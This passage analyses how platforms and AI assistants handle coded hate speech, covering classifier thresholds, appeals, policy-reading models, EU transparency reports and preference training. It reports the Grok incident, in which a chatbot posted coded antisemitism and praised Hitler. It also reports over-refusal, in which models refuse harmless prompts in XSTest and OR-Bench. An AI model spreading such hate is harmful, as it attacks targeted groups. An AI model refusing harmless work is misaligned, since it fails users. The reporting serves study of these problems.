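A platform would remove a post with a 40% chance of violation under the first two rows and leave it up under the last two. People who agree on all the evidence can therefore still disagree about what to do, as members of the Oversight Board partly did over "From the River to the Sea".

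The company usually decides how much weight each consequence gets, and its interests differ from those of its users. In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) point out that a business may think mainly of what human moderators cost, while users are more concerned about having to see hateful posts. They asked 160 people to rate a fictional platform's decisions about 40 tweets, half of them hateful. Participants objected more when the platform acted against a harmless tweet than when it missed a hateful one. If only these two kinds of mistake count, the threshold for acting against a post should be above 50%.

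But averaging users' answers gives little weight to the few people a post attacks. The two Jewish members of Frank's town group might consider a missed attack much worse than the other 298 members do, and the platform has to decide how much weight to give those two members' answers.

The threshold also works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. For all three models that Lammerts and colleagues tested, the best confidence threshold was much higher on posts from a new source than on posts like those in the training data. A platform should therefore recheck its threshold when its users change or when the coded language they use changes.

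### Warnings, reduced reach and human review

A platform can also put a warning on a post, show it to fewer people, or send it to a human reviewer. In this example, limiting a post halves the harm if it breaks the rule and harms the writer slightly if it doesn't. A review counts as a loss of 0.3, whatever the result.

| Action | Cost if the post breaks the rule | Cost if it doesn't | Expected cost at a 30% chance |
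|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it up | 3 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Add a warning or reduce its reach | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.59 |
| Remove it | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Ask a reviewer who is always right | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Ask a reviewer who is wrong one time in five | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

Without reviewers, the platform should leave up posts with less than a 12% chance of violating the rules, limit those between 12% and 35%, and remove the rest. If reviewers are always right, it should send them every post with a 10% to 70% chance, and limiting is never the best choice. If reviewers are wrong one time in five, review is the best option only between about 33% and 36%. Reviewers are most likely to be wrong about disputed posts, so human review of these posts helps much less than it seems to, unless the reviewer has information the classifier lacked, such as the thread or an explanation of the coded language.

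A warning that explains a coded message may weaken the message's effect, as Jesse Jackson's accusation seems to have done in 1988, but it also publicly associates Frank with antisemitism. Reducing the post's reach avoids that, but he may never notice, in which case he can't contest the decision.

Human review is also expensive at scale. *HateDay* (2024) estimated that catching more than 80% of hateful tweets with the best public models of the time would require people to read at least 10% of all daily tweets. Reading 1% would catch only 20–40% of hateful tweets in most languages and countries. Detection has improved, but *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* still puts the cost of catching 80% of hate speech in eight languages at between 2.8% and 16.6% of revenue, depending on how many people check each tweet and how fast they work. It found that preventing 80% of user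 engagement with hate speech was far more feasible, since moderators can concentrate on the posts that attract the most engagement.

### What appeals can show

An appeal can give the platform evidence it didn't have. Frank can explain that he meant the factory's owners and point to his earlier posts about them. This evidence should change the decision if the rule depends on intent, but may not if the rule depends on how an informed reader would understand the words.

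*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) cites European Commission figures showing that users in the EU contested about 165 million moderation decisions over two years and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. Independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed from the first half of 2025. These figures cover every kind of moderation, and neither percentage shows how often platforms make mistakes overall, because users choose which decisions to contest.

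Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, argue that appeals can nevertheless prove that a platform has missed a target. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, and reverses 47,000 of them on appeal without seeing new evidence. By the platform's own standard, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, even if the people who appealed were unrepresentative. The platform could have met its target only if more than 36% of the reversals were mistakes.

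Few reversals don't prove that a platform has made few mistakes, because its users may rarely appeal. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that reversals won't reveal an error if the first reviewers and the appeal reviewers misread the policy in the same way. This is a particular risk with coded speech. If neither reviewer knows the code, both will reject a report of a coded attack, and the platform's records will show two consistent decisions.

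### Classifiers that read the rule

An ordinary classifier learns its standard from labelled posts, so a company that changes its rule has to relabel posts and retrain the model. A policy-conditioned classifier takes the rule as input along with each post, so the company can change the standard by editing the rule.

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe a small model of this kind. An engineer gives it a written policy and a post, and it returns a single 0 or 1. They trained it as follows:

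1. They wrote a moderate policy for each of seven kinds of harm, including hate speech.
2. They wrote stricter and looser versions, for example by adding or removing protected groups.
3. They labelled the same posts under every version, mostly with an AI tool.
4. They trained the model on each combination of policy, post and label.

CoPE can't succeed by learning what hate speech usually looks like, because the same post breaks one policy and complies with another. It had an F1 of 91% on new hate speech posts and policies, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, a much larger model. Both scored 84% on an outside dataset.

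These scores apply to unusually clear rules. Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model reword each policy and the AI tool label posts under both wordings. They revised the policy until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. They also excluded criteria that depend on the writer's intentions. The ban on "attacks in coded language" that Frank's platform uses would probably fail this test, because readers would apply it differently to a man who doesn't know the code.

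The platform could replace it with a clearer rule: "Remove posts that accuse cosmopolitans or globalists of disloyalty, whatever the writer meant." Frank's post would then come down. If the platform added "unless the thread shows that the writer means particular business owners", the post might stay up, provided the model could see the thread. Neither version requires relabelling, and the dispute is now about one sentence that users can read and criticise.

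But whoever writes that sentence now has the power that annotators had before. A company could add "sex-based rights" to its list on the word of one critic, as the glossary did, and the model would apply the entry to every post. A moderator who sees only a 0 or 1 also can't tell that informed readers would disagree. Chakrabarti and colleagues accept that their method doesn't settle what a platform should permit.

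Some newer models can also explain their decisions. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) presents an NVIDIA model that takes a custom policy along with text, an image or both. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, on request, the categories violated and its reasoning. The reasoning may help a person check a decision, but the model's average F1 on two tests of custom policies was 0.85 with or without it.

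### Instructions and examples on Bluesky

A platform can also show a model past decisions instead of explaining its policy. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared the two approaches on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled each post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled their disagreements. These are the results for 1,000 randomly chosen posts:

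| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 with the written policy | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 with ten typical examples per label | 0.59 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 0.22 |

Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts broke the policy, so the first two rows differ by roughly one post. They differ more clearly in cost. With Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, using examples took about three times as much money and time, mainly because the models had to process many extra posts and images for each decision. Adding specific rules to the bare label descriptions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

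Most of Bluesky's labels concern sexual content, gore or self-harm. The label closest to hate speech is "intolerance", which human moderators assign under detailed rules that Bluesky doesn't publish. The scores are therefore weak evidence about coded hate.

Majumdar and colleagues asked two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, to quote the parts of the policy that supported each decision. The models tended to cite the same rules when they chose the same label (a correlation of 0.82), but less so when they disagreed (0.58). For example, given a crude insult involving Christ, Gemma focused on the attack on Christians and chose "intolerance", while Qwen focused on the language and chose "rude".

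Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.27), whereas the researchers had reached 0.81 when labelling the whole collection. The same written policy was clear enough for most posts but didn't settle the disputed ones, even for people who had studied it closely.

### Deciding by precedent

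Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, go further and let past cases make the decision. Their system, CaseLaw, was built at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu and works like this:

1. A language model extracts the main claim, the topic, the type of expression and the riskiest phrases from a post.
2. The system finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 that moderators have already labelled.
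3. Each of these precedents votes for its own label if it is similar enough to the new post. The required similarity is set separately for each precedent.
4. The label with the most votes wins. If no precedent is similar enough to vote, the post goes to a human reviewer.

To change the policy, moderators relabel the affected precedents. Lu and colleagues tested this on posts about hostility between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then introduced exceptions that changed the labels of a fifth of the posts. The table gives averages over the four levels:

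| Method | Precision and recall, original policy | Precision and recall, revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% and 83.9% | 82.9% and 82.8% |
| A model that reads similar cases before deciding | 79.5% and 78.6% | 66.0% and 66.1% |
| A model trained on labelled posts | 77.2% and 76.6% | 65.1% and 65.6% |

CaseLaw avoids retraining, but people still have to relabel precedents, about 8,000 of the 40,000 if the changes were spread evenly. People who disagree about what counts as hateful will also disagree about those labels. Suppose the majority label among nine similar precedents decides whether Frank's post stays up, and five are labeled "permitted" and four "coded attack". The post stays up, but if a moderator relabels one of the five as "coded attack", it comes down. If the platform let Frank see the nine precedents, he could at least argue that his post differs from them.

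Sending unfamiliar posts to reviewers is a sensible safeguard, but it may miss new codes. A coded post can look much like an ordinary complaint about the rich. If the library contains many such complaints, the system will match the post to them and permit it without sending it to a reviewer.

### Whether models apply a rule's purpose

Rules against hate speech are meant to protect the groups it targets, so a moderator who kept that purpose in mind would not remove a post in which a member of such a group uses a reclaimed slur affectionately. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether models can tell such posts from attacks.

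One study tested four models built for moderation, four general-purpose models and Perspective API on the 300 posts from the earlier study of reclaimed slurs. It classed the use in each post as reclaimed or derogatory by the majority vote of at least five members of the community concerned.

The models' agreement with the majority vote was close to chance. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all posts, and for the slur against black people it was below zero, or worse than chance, for nearly every model. About 59% of the uses were reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after the researchers gave them definitions of the two uses. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

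Sometimes a model flagged posts that its written policy allowed. Meta's Llama Guard 3 follows a policy against content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race. Friendly uses of reclaimed slurs do neither, but the model often flagged them, usually as hate, the same category it gave to real attacks.

Rewriting the rule helped some models. When Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language is not a violation, its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 13 percentage points on reclaimed posts and by 6 on derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model became more lenient but no better at distinguishing reclaimed from derogatory use. The larger fall on reclaimed posts suggests it may have improved slightly, though at the risk of missing more attacks. Definitions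 raised F1 for three other models and lowered it for two.

The test was harder for the models than for the annotators, who were asked to suppose that the writer belonged to the group. The basic prompt didn't tell the models to suppose this, and the models built for moderation mostly judged the text under their own safety categories. The annotators also often disagreed with one another, so the majority vote is an unreliable standard. WildGuard was designed to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts, and none of the models was among the best available in 2026. The results are good evidence against using these models to remove posts that contain reclaimed slurs, but they don't show that a current model would fail in the same way if it were told who is speaking.

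Chance and Chang recommend sending a post to human reviewers when its meaning depends on who wrote it. Those reviewers will need some information about the writer, which the models lacked, or they will have to guess.

### Legal duties to report errors and give reasons

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. Since July 2025, a standard template has included fields for accuracy, precision and recall, along with the method used to calculate them.

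Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports that used the template, which cover the second half of 2025. These are some of the figures that platforms gave for their automated moderation as a whole:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
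| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's 100% accuracy is compatible with missing almost half of all violations, because nearly all posts are harmless. Suppose 100 of a million posts break the rules, and a classifier removes 52 of them, along with two harmless posts. Its recall is 52% and its precision is 96%, yet its accuracy is 99.995%.

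The figures also can't be used to rank the platforms. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the law doesn't define "accuracy". One company can have people recheck a random sample of removals, while another can count every removal that it didn't reverse on appeal. The second company could improve its figure by granting fewer appeals. The law also doesn't require platforms to set a target error rate in advance. Of the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied, only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages, and X covered seven. Overall figures like those in the table combine hate speech with nudity and spam, and disputed posts with clear ones.

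The Act also requires platforms to give a statement of reasons when they restrict a post because it is illegal or breaks their terms, and to send these statements to a public database. X reported about 388,000 actions in response to notices of illegal content, but Trujillo and colleagues found no matching statements in the database. They also cite earlier studies showing that platforms mostly say a post broke their terms without naming the provision. If the platform tells Frank only that his post broke its terms, he can't know whether it objected to "cosmopolitan elite" or to the remark about loyalty, so he won't know what to contest in an appeal.

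## How an AI assistant should treat disputed speech

If a platform removes Frank's post without explaining why, he might paste it into an AI assistant and ask what is wrong with it. Unlike a classifier that returns only a score, the assistant can explain both readings of "cosmopolitan elite" and tell him that the line about loyalty strengthens the hostile reading.

An AI assistant writes text, so it can spread coded speech as well as explain it. The right response depends on how a coded phrase came up in the conversation.

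### Four situations

| How the phrase comes up | Example | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks about it | "Is this post hateful?" | Give both readings, say how likely each is, and say what evidence would decide |
| The user asks for text containing it | "Write a leaflet saying the cosmopolitan elite sold out our town" | Write the leaflet about the factory's owners and mention the second meaning |
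| The user uses it in passing | "My cosmopolitan friends want a hotel in Lisbon" | Recommend hotels |
| The assistant would be the first to use it | "Why did our factory close?" | Choose other words |

Most of the evidence that would settle what Frank's post means is outside its text. Earlier posts about the factory's owners would support the innocent reading, and earlier posts about Jewish bankers would support the hostile one. When a user asks about the post, the assistant can ask whether they have seen any earlier posts like these. If a moderator asks whether the post breaks a particular rule, the assistant should apply that rule, give one answer, and say that the case is close.

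The assistant can write the leaflet, attacking the owners as fiercely as the user likes, and tell the user in a sentence about the phrase's antisemitic history. A user who didn't know will probably be glad to hear it before printing 500 copies. A novelist writing a speech for a 1930s demagogue needs the phrase because of its hostile meaning, and the assistant should provide it. If a user wants wording that antisemites will recognise and moderators won't, the assistant should refuse, because the purpose is plain. In unclear cases, asking "Do you mean Jews?" achieves little, since anyone using a code can easily deny it.

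When a user writes a coded phrase in passing, it can be hard to decide whether an assistant should comment on it. In Ruth's calculation, 98 of the 158 posts containing a coded phrase came from people who weren't bigoted, so an assistant that commented on every use would mostly lecture innocent people. Yet only those people would learn anything from the comment. It helps to consider where the text is going. If Frank asks for a grammar check before he publishes his post, one sentence about the phrase's second meaning could save him a lot of trouble, but a user who writes the phrase while booking a hotel doesn't need the explanation.

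When the assistant would be the one introducing the phrase, it can say "the owners" instead without losing anything, so even a small chance that readers will hear an attack is a good reason to avoid the phrase. That standard would be too strict for Frank, who has his own reasons for his wording.

### Grok and "every damn time"

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted coded antisemitism, as NPR and other news outlets reported. An account under the name Cindy Steinberg had appeared to celebrate the deaths of children in floods in Texas. Grok condemned the account and wrote "every damn time" about the surname. Antisemites use that phrase to suggest that the person behind any wrong is always Jewish. Grok also praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

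None of the three words is hostile, so a keyword filter would pass them. Their meaning comes from the surname beside them. Looking for the speaker's intent would not help either, because no person chose the words.

xAI apologised four days later. It blamed a change to the software that gives Grok its instructions, which had been live for 16 hours, and said the underlying model was not at fault. The instructions told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the posts it answered and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. According to xAI, this made Grok echo extremist posts by X users, and the company removed the code.

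xAI's explanation is plausible, but the company had an interest in blaming the instructions instead of the model. Instructions can make a model use a code only if the model has already learned it or can copy it from the conversation. A developer could test for this before release by giving an assistant the same offensive post twice, once under the name Steinberg and once under the name Peterson, and comparing the replies.

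### The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave. Its 27 October 2025 version bans hateful content aimed at protected groups, including slurs and demeaning language, and no developer or user can switch the ban off. The assistant may still discuss hateful content critically, analytically or for education, as long as it doesn't endorse it. A separate rule lets the assistant classify, translate or correct text that a user supplies, even if it would not be allowed to write such text. OpenAI gives content moderation and annotation as legitimate reasons for these requests.

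These rules allow an assistant to explain Frank's post and correct its grammar. Paraphrasing it is less straightforward, because the rule on supplied text forbids adding hateful content or filling in missing parts. A plain-language version might read "Jews sold this town out", which is worse than what Frank pasted. The assistant can still say that some readers understand the post that way, because that is analysis.

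In its section on illicit behaviour, OpenAI says that when intent is unclear and nothing else rules the request out, the assistant should normally assume the best and help. OpenAI also says it should never question users about their intentions to decide whether to refuse. This guidance suits the leaflet request well, though OpenAI didn't write it for coded speech.

OpenAI's default on moral questions is for the assistant to present relevant context and perspectives without taking a stance. The assistant should still say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong, and avoid false neutrality where there is no valid opposing view. It should also give each perspective attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. The question "Is Frank's post hateful?" falls partly under each of these instructions, because the history of "cosmopolitan" is a matter of evidence, but reasonable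 people can disagree about whether careless use of the word deserves to be called hateful.

OpenAI has since replaced this version. The version of 29 October 2026 is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* on the updates between October 2025 and August 2026 mention no change to the rule on hateful content. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and in practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The 2025 examples for hateful content have the same weakness. They include a request for taunts against a gay schoolchild and one for reasons to put Christians in camps, but nothing with a second meaning.

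Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is the final authority on how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It sets a few absolute prohibitions, on matters such as weapons of mass destruction, but hate speech is not among them. For most borderline requests, Claude is meant to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work best for the whole group. On contested political questions, it should by default give balanced information in neutral terms and keep its opinions to itself, without creating a false balance.

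Suppose 1,000 people ask what "cosmopolitan elite" means to antisemites. Nearly all of them will be students, moderators or people who have just seen the phrase, and the few antisemites already know the answer, so Claude should explain it. Suppose instead that the 1,000 people ask for ten new code words for Jews that moderators haven't seen before. Some will be researchers testing a filter, but a single antisemite could use the list the same day. Refusing is more reasonable here, even if most of the people asking mean well.

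OpenAI's approach makes it easier for an outsider to identify which rule an answer broke. Anthropic's works better for cases that nobody thought to list, but two people could apply it carefully and choose different responses to the leaflet request.

Neither company promises that its models always comply. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec.

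A company can also ask the public to write the rules. Anthropic (2023) invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Most statements drew broad agreement, though the voting software identified two groups with different opinions. The first of the 75 resulting principles was to choose the response that is "least dangerous or hateful", which people could all support even if they disagreed about whether Frank's post is hateful.

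### Refusing harmless questions

An assistant that refuses to discuss coded speech fails the people most likely to need it explained, including moderators and members of the targeted group. OpenAI tells its models not to avoid a subject just because it is sensitive, reasoning that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is itself a kind of agenda.

Researchers test for unnecessary refusals with harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 of them, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% outright with Meta's default instructions and 14% without them, so much of the problem came from those cautious instructions rather than from training. OR-Bench, a 2024 test with 80,000 prompts, found that models that refused toxic requests more often also tended to refuse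 harmless ones more often.

Companies have replaced the models in both tests, so the figures are weak evidence about today's assistants. The tests also measure only whether a model answers. An assistant that told Leah "Cosmopolitan just means worldly" would pass, even though she needed to know that the word has also been used as a coded insult for Jews.

### How preference training hides a split

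Published rules influence an assistant, and so does training on people's preferences. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) explains that annotators see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Engineers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores any answer, and then adjust the assistant to produce answers that score highly.

The standard formula links the scores to the choices:

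log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = r(A) − r(B)

P is the share of comparisons in which annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and r is an answer's score. In an invented example, 100 annotators compare two replies to the question "Is Frank's post hateful?". The short reply calls the post a complaint about the rich, while the full reply explains both readings.

| | Mild shared preference | Split between groups |
|---|---|---|
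| How annotators choose | Each picks the short reply six times in ten | 60 always pick the short reply and 40 never do |
| Comparisons that the short reply wins | 60% | 60% |
| Difference in score | 0.41 | 0.41 |

In the first case, nobody has a strong preference between the replies. In the second, 40 people reject the short reply every time, perhaps because they know the code. The reward model gives the same scores in both cases because it is trained only on the pooled 60%.

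The next stage of training can then nearly eliminate the minority's choice. Engineers usually penalise the assistant for moving too far from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best the assistant can do is:

new odds of A = old odds of A × e^(score difference ÷ β)

Suppose the assistant originally gave each reply half the time, and β is 0.1. The score difference divided by β is about 4.05, so the odds of the short reply rise from 1 to about 58. The assistant then gives the short reply 98% of the time, although annotators favored it only 60 to 40. With β at 1, the assistant would give the short reply 60% of the time, but it would learn much less from annotators about everything else.

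If the developer records who made each choice, she can tell the two cases apart. Over ten similar comparisons, annotators who share a mild preference for the short reply would each pick it about six times, while those in the split pool would each pick it ten times or never.

### Do people disagree about assistants' answers?

Aroyo and colleagues built the DICES dataset in 2023 to measure disagreement about the safety of chatbot conversations. In one part, 123 people judged each of 350 conversations. With that many ratings, if 40% of raters call a conversation unsafe, the typical error in that figure is about four percentage points, so a developer can tell a real split from chance on a single conversation. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) cites Aroyo and colleagues' finding that judgements of harm differed measurably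 by gender and age, though such differences are usually small on average.

Naseem and colleagues had three language models rate prompts adapted from DICES, each with a demographic profile attached. The models' ratings barely changed with the profile, which the researchers present as a sign of robustness. But a model that ignored the profiles would also give unchanged ratings, so this result doesn't count against the evidence that people differ.

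The PRISM dataset, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, covers more countries. About 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the replies. The models' ranking changed depending on which region's participants the researchers counted. But participants chose their own topics, so some of the differences may come from the topics rather than the participants' standards. Participants also rated replies for general quality, which makes PRISM weaker evidence than DICES about safety. Neither dataset was designed to test coded speech.

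A reward model can also treat people differently because of the language they use. Mire and colleagues took 1,843 requests, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used a program to translate them into African American Language (called African American English in earlier studies). All 17 reward models they tested then picked the preferred answer less often, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favoured the answer that gave a PIN when the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?".

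The researchers then checked which variety the models scored higher. With the machine translations, all 17 gave the mainstream version the higher score. With pairs of texts that people had written, six did so, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no clear difference. Clumsy translation may therefore partly explain the first result. Speakers of African American Language had rated translations from one of the two methods only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of a problem, although awkward translation could contribute to that too.

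### Training methods that keep the split

Some researchers try to detect disagreement without records of who made each choice. Suppose half the annotators would score a divisive answer at 3 and half at −3, while everyone would score a second answer at 0, so both average 0. Each is then compared with a good answer that everyone scores at 2 and a bad one that everyone scores at −2. The second answer always loses to the good one and always beats the bad one. The divisive answer wins half its comparisons against each, and no single score can produce that pattern.

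Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2023, uses such patterns to estimate a range of scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign to the developer that people disagree. The researchers tested the method on comparisons that annotators had made, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. When they judged each answer by the low end of its range, the reward model preferred the harmful reply roughly half as often in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round safety training, with little loss of helpfulness. The split in this experiment was between two sets of instructions, so the result is only indirect evidence about groups of people who read a post differently.

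MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, sorts annotators into groups, trains a reward model for each, and then trains the assistant to raise the score of whichever group is least satisfied. In this invented example, group 1 has 60% of the annotators and group 2 has 40%:

| Reply about Frank's post | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls it harmless | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 2 |
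| Gives both readings | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Calls it antisemitic | 1 | 8 | 3.8 | 1 |

An assistant trained on the average would call the post harmless, while one trained with MaxMin-RLHF would give the reply with both readings. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, the method improved results for minority groups by more than 33% over training with a single reward model, without making them worse for the majority. However, the researchers had built the groups' preferences into the data, for instance by having one group favour positive reviews and the other short ones, and real annotators are much harder to sort into groups.

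The method has two weaknesses for disputed speech. First, comparisons show how much a group prefers one answer to another, but not how satisfied it is overall. If 5 were added to all of group 2's scores, they would fit its choices just as well, but group 1 would become the less satisfied group for two of the three replies. So the developer has to decide how to align the two groups' scales. Second, the method gives every group a veto. If Carl and his friends from the extremist forum formed a group, the assistant would have to keep them content as well.

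Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways an assistant can reflect a range of views. An Overton-pluralistic assistant presents all the reasonable answers, a steerable one answers from the viewpoint the user or developer requests, and a distributional one gives each answer as often as people in a given population would. They also report evidence that standard training moves models further from the human distribution of answers.

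Each kind of assistant suits a different user. Frank needs the Overton assistant, which gives both readings. A moderator needs a steerable assistant that will apply the platform's policy. A researcher simulating ten annotators needs the distributional assistant, which would call the post hateful about four times in ten. If ordinary users got the distributional assistant, about four in ten would be told that the post was hateful, the rest would be told that it wasn't, and none would learn that people disagree.

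Steering becomes a problem when the user hasn't asked for it. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven models hints about a user's age, gender or race through names, direct statements or earlier conversations, some of them from PRISM. The hints could change the answers to the same question, including medical questions for which doctors had confirmed that the user's background should make no difference. Direct statements had stronger effects than subtler hints, and which groups got different answers depended on the kind of hint. The models were older, and none of the questions concerned coded speech. Still, a developer should check that an assistant gives Naomi and Carl the same account of what "cosmopolitan" can mean. The assistant could reasonably explain more to Leah, who doesn't know the code, but only because of what she has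 said she knows.

### Giving both readings or choosing one

Critics can object that an assistant that always gives both readings helps bigots disguise what they mean. A bigot chooses the phrase because it has an innocent meaning, and the assistant, an apparently neutral source, then repeats that meaning to anyone who asks. Readers may also assume that two explanations of equal length are equally likely.

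The opposite complaint is that an assistant takes a political side when it declares one reading correct. A moderator's judgement affects one post at a time, whereas OpenAI notes that such systems interact with hundreds of millions of people. If an assistant adopted the glossary's view of "sex-based rights", it could tell all of them that the phrase is code for hostility to trans people.

Companies have had a commercial and political reason to fear the second complaint more. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its work on "political even-handedness" while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness on Anthropic's own test, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%. But an assistant that called every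 disputed phrase harmless, whoever used it, would also treat both political sides alike, and it would often be wrong about coded speech.

The first complaint is strong against an assistant that only lists the readings. "It can be taken two ways" is true of a phrase with a 6% chance of being hostile and of one with a 95% chance, so it tells the user almost nothing. The complaint is much weaker if the assistant says which reading is more likely and why. Stating the hostile reading openly can also weaken it, as the Horton case suggests, so an assistant that leaves it out to seem neutral gives a bigot better cover than one that explains it.

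The second complaint depends on what people disagree about. With "cosmopolitan elite", they may disagree about what the writer meant, and an assistant can weigh the evidence as it would for any factual question. Reporting the antisemitic history of "cosmopolitan", or that accusing Jews of disloyalty is an old slander, doesn't take a political side. With "sex-based rights", people disagree about whether the writer's view is bigoted, so the assistant should say who holds each position and give their best reasons, without presenting one side's verdict as the definition of the phrase.

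Some users will still insist on a yes or no. For Frank's post, the assistant could say that most people who know the phrase's history would advise him not to use it, but that the post alone doesn't show he meant Jews. It could add that a second post about "globalist bankers" would make his explanation much harder to believe.
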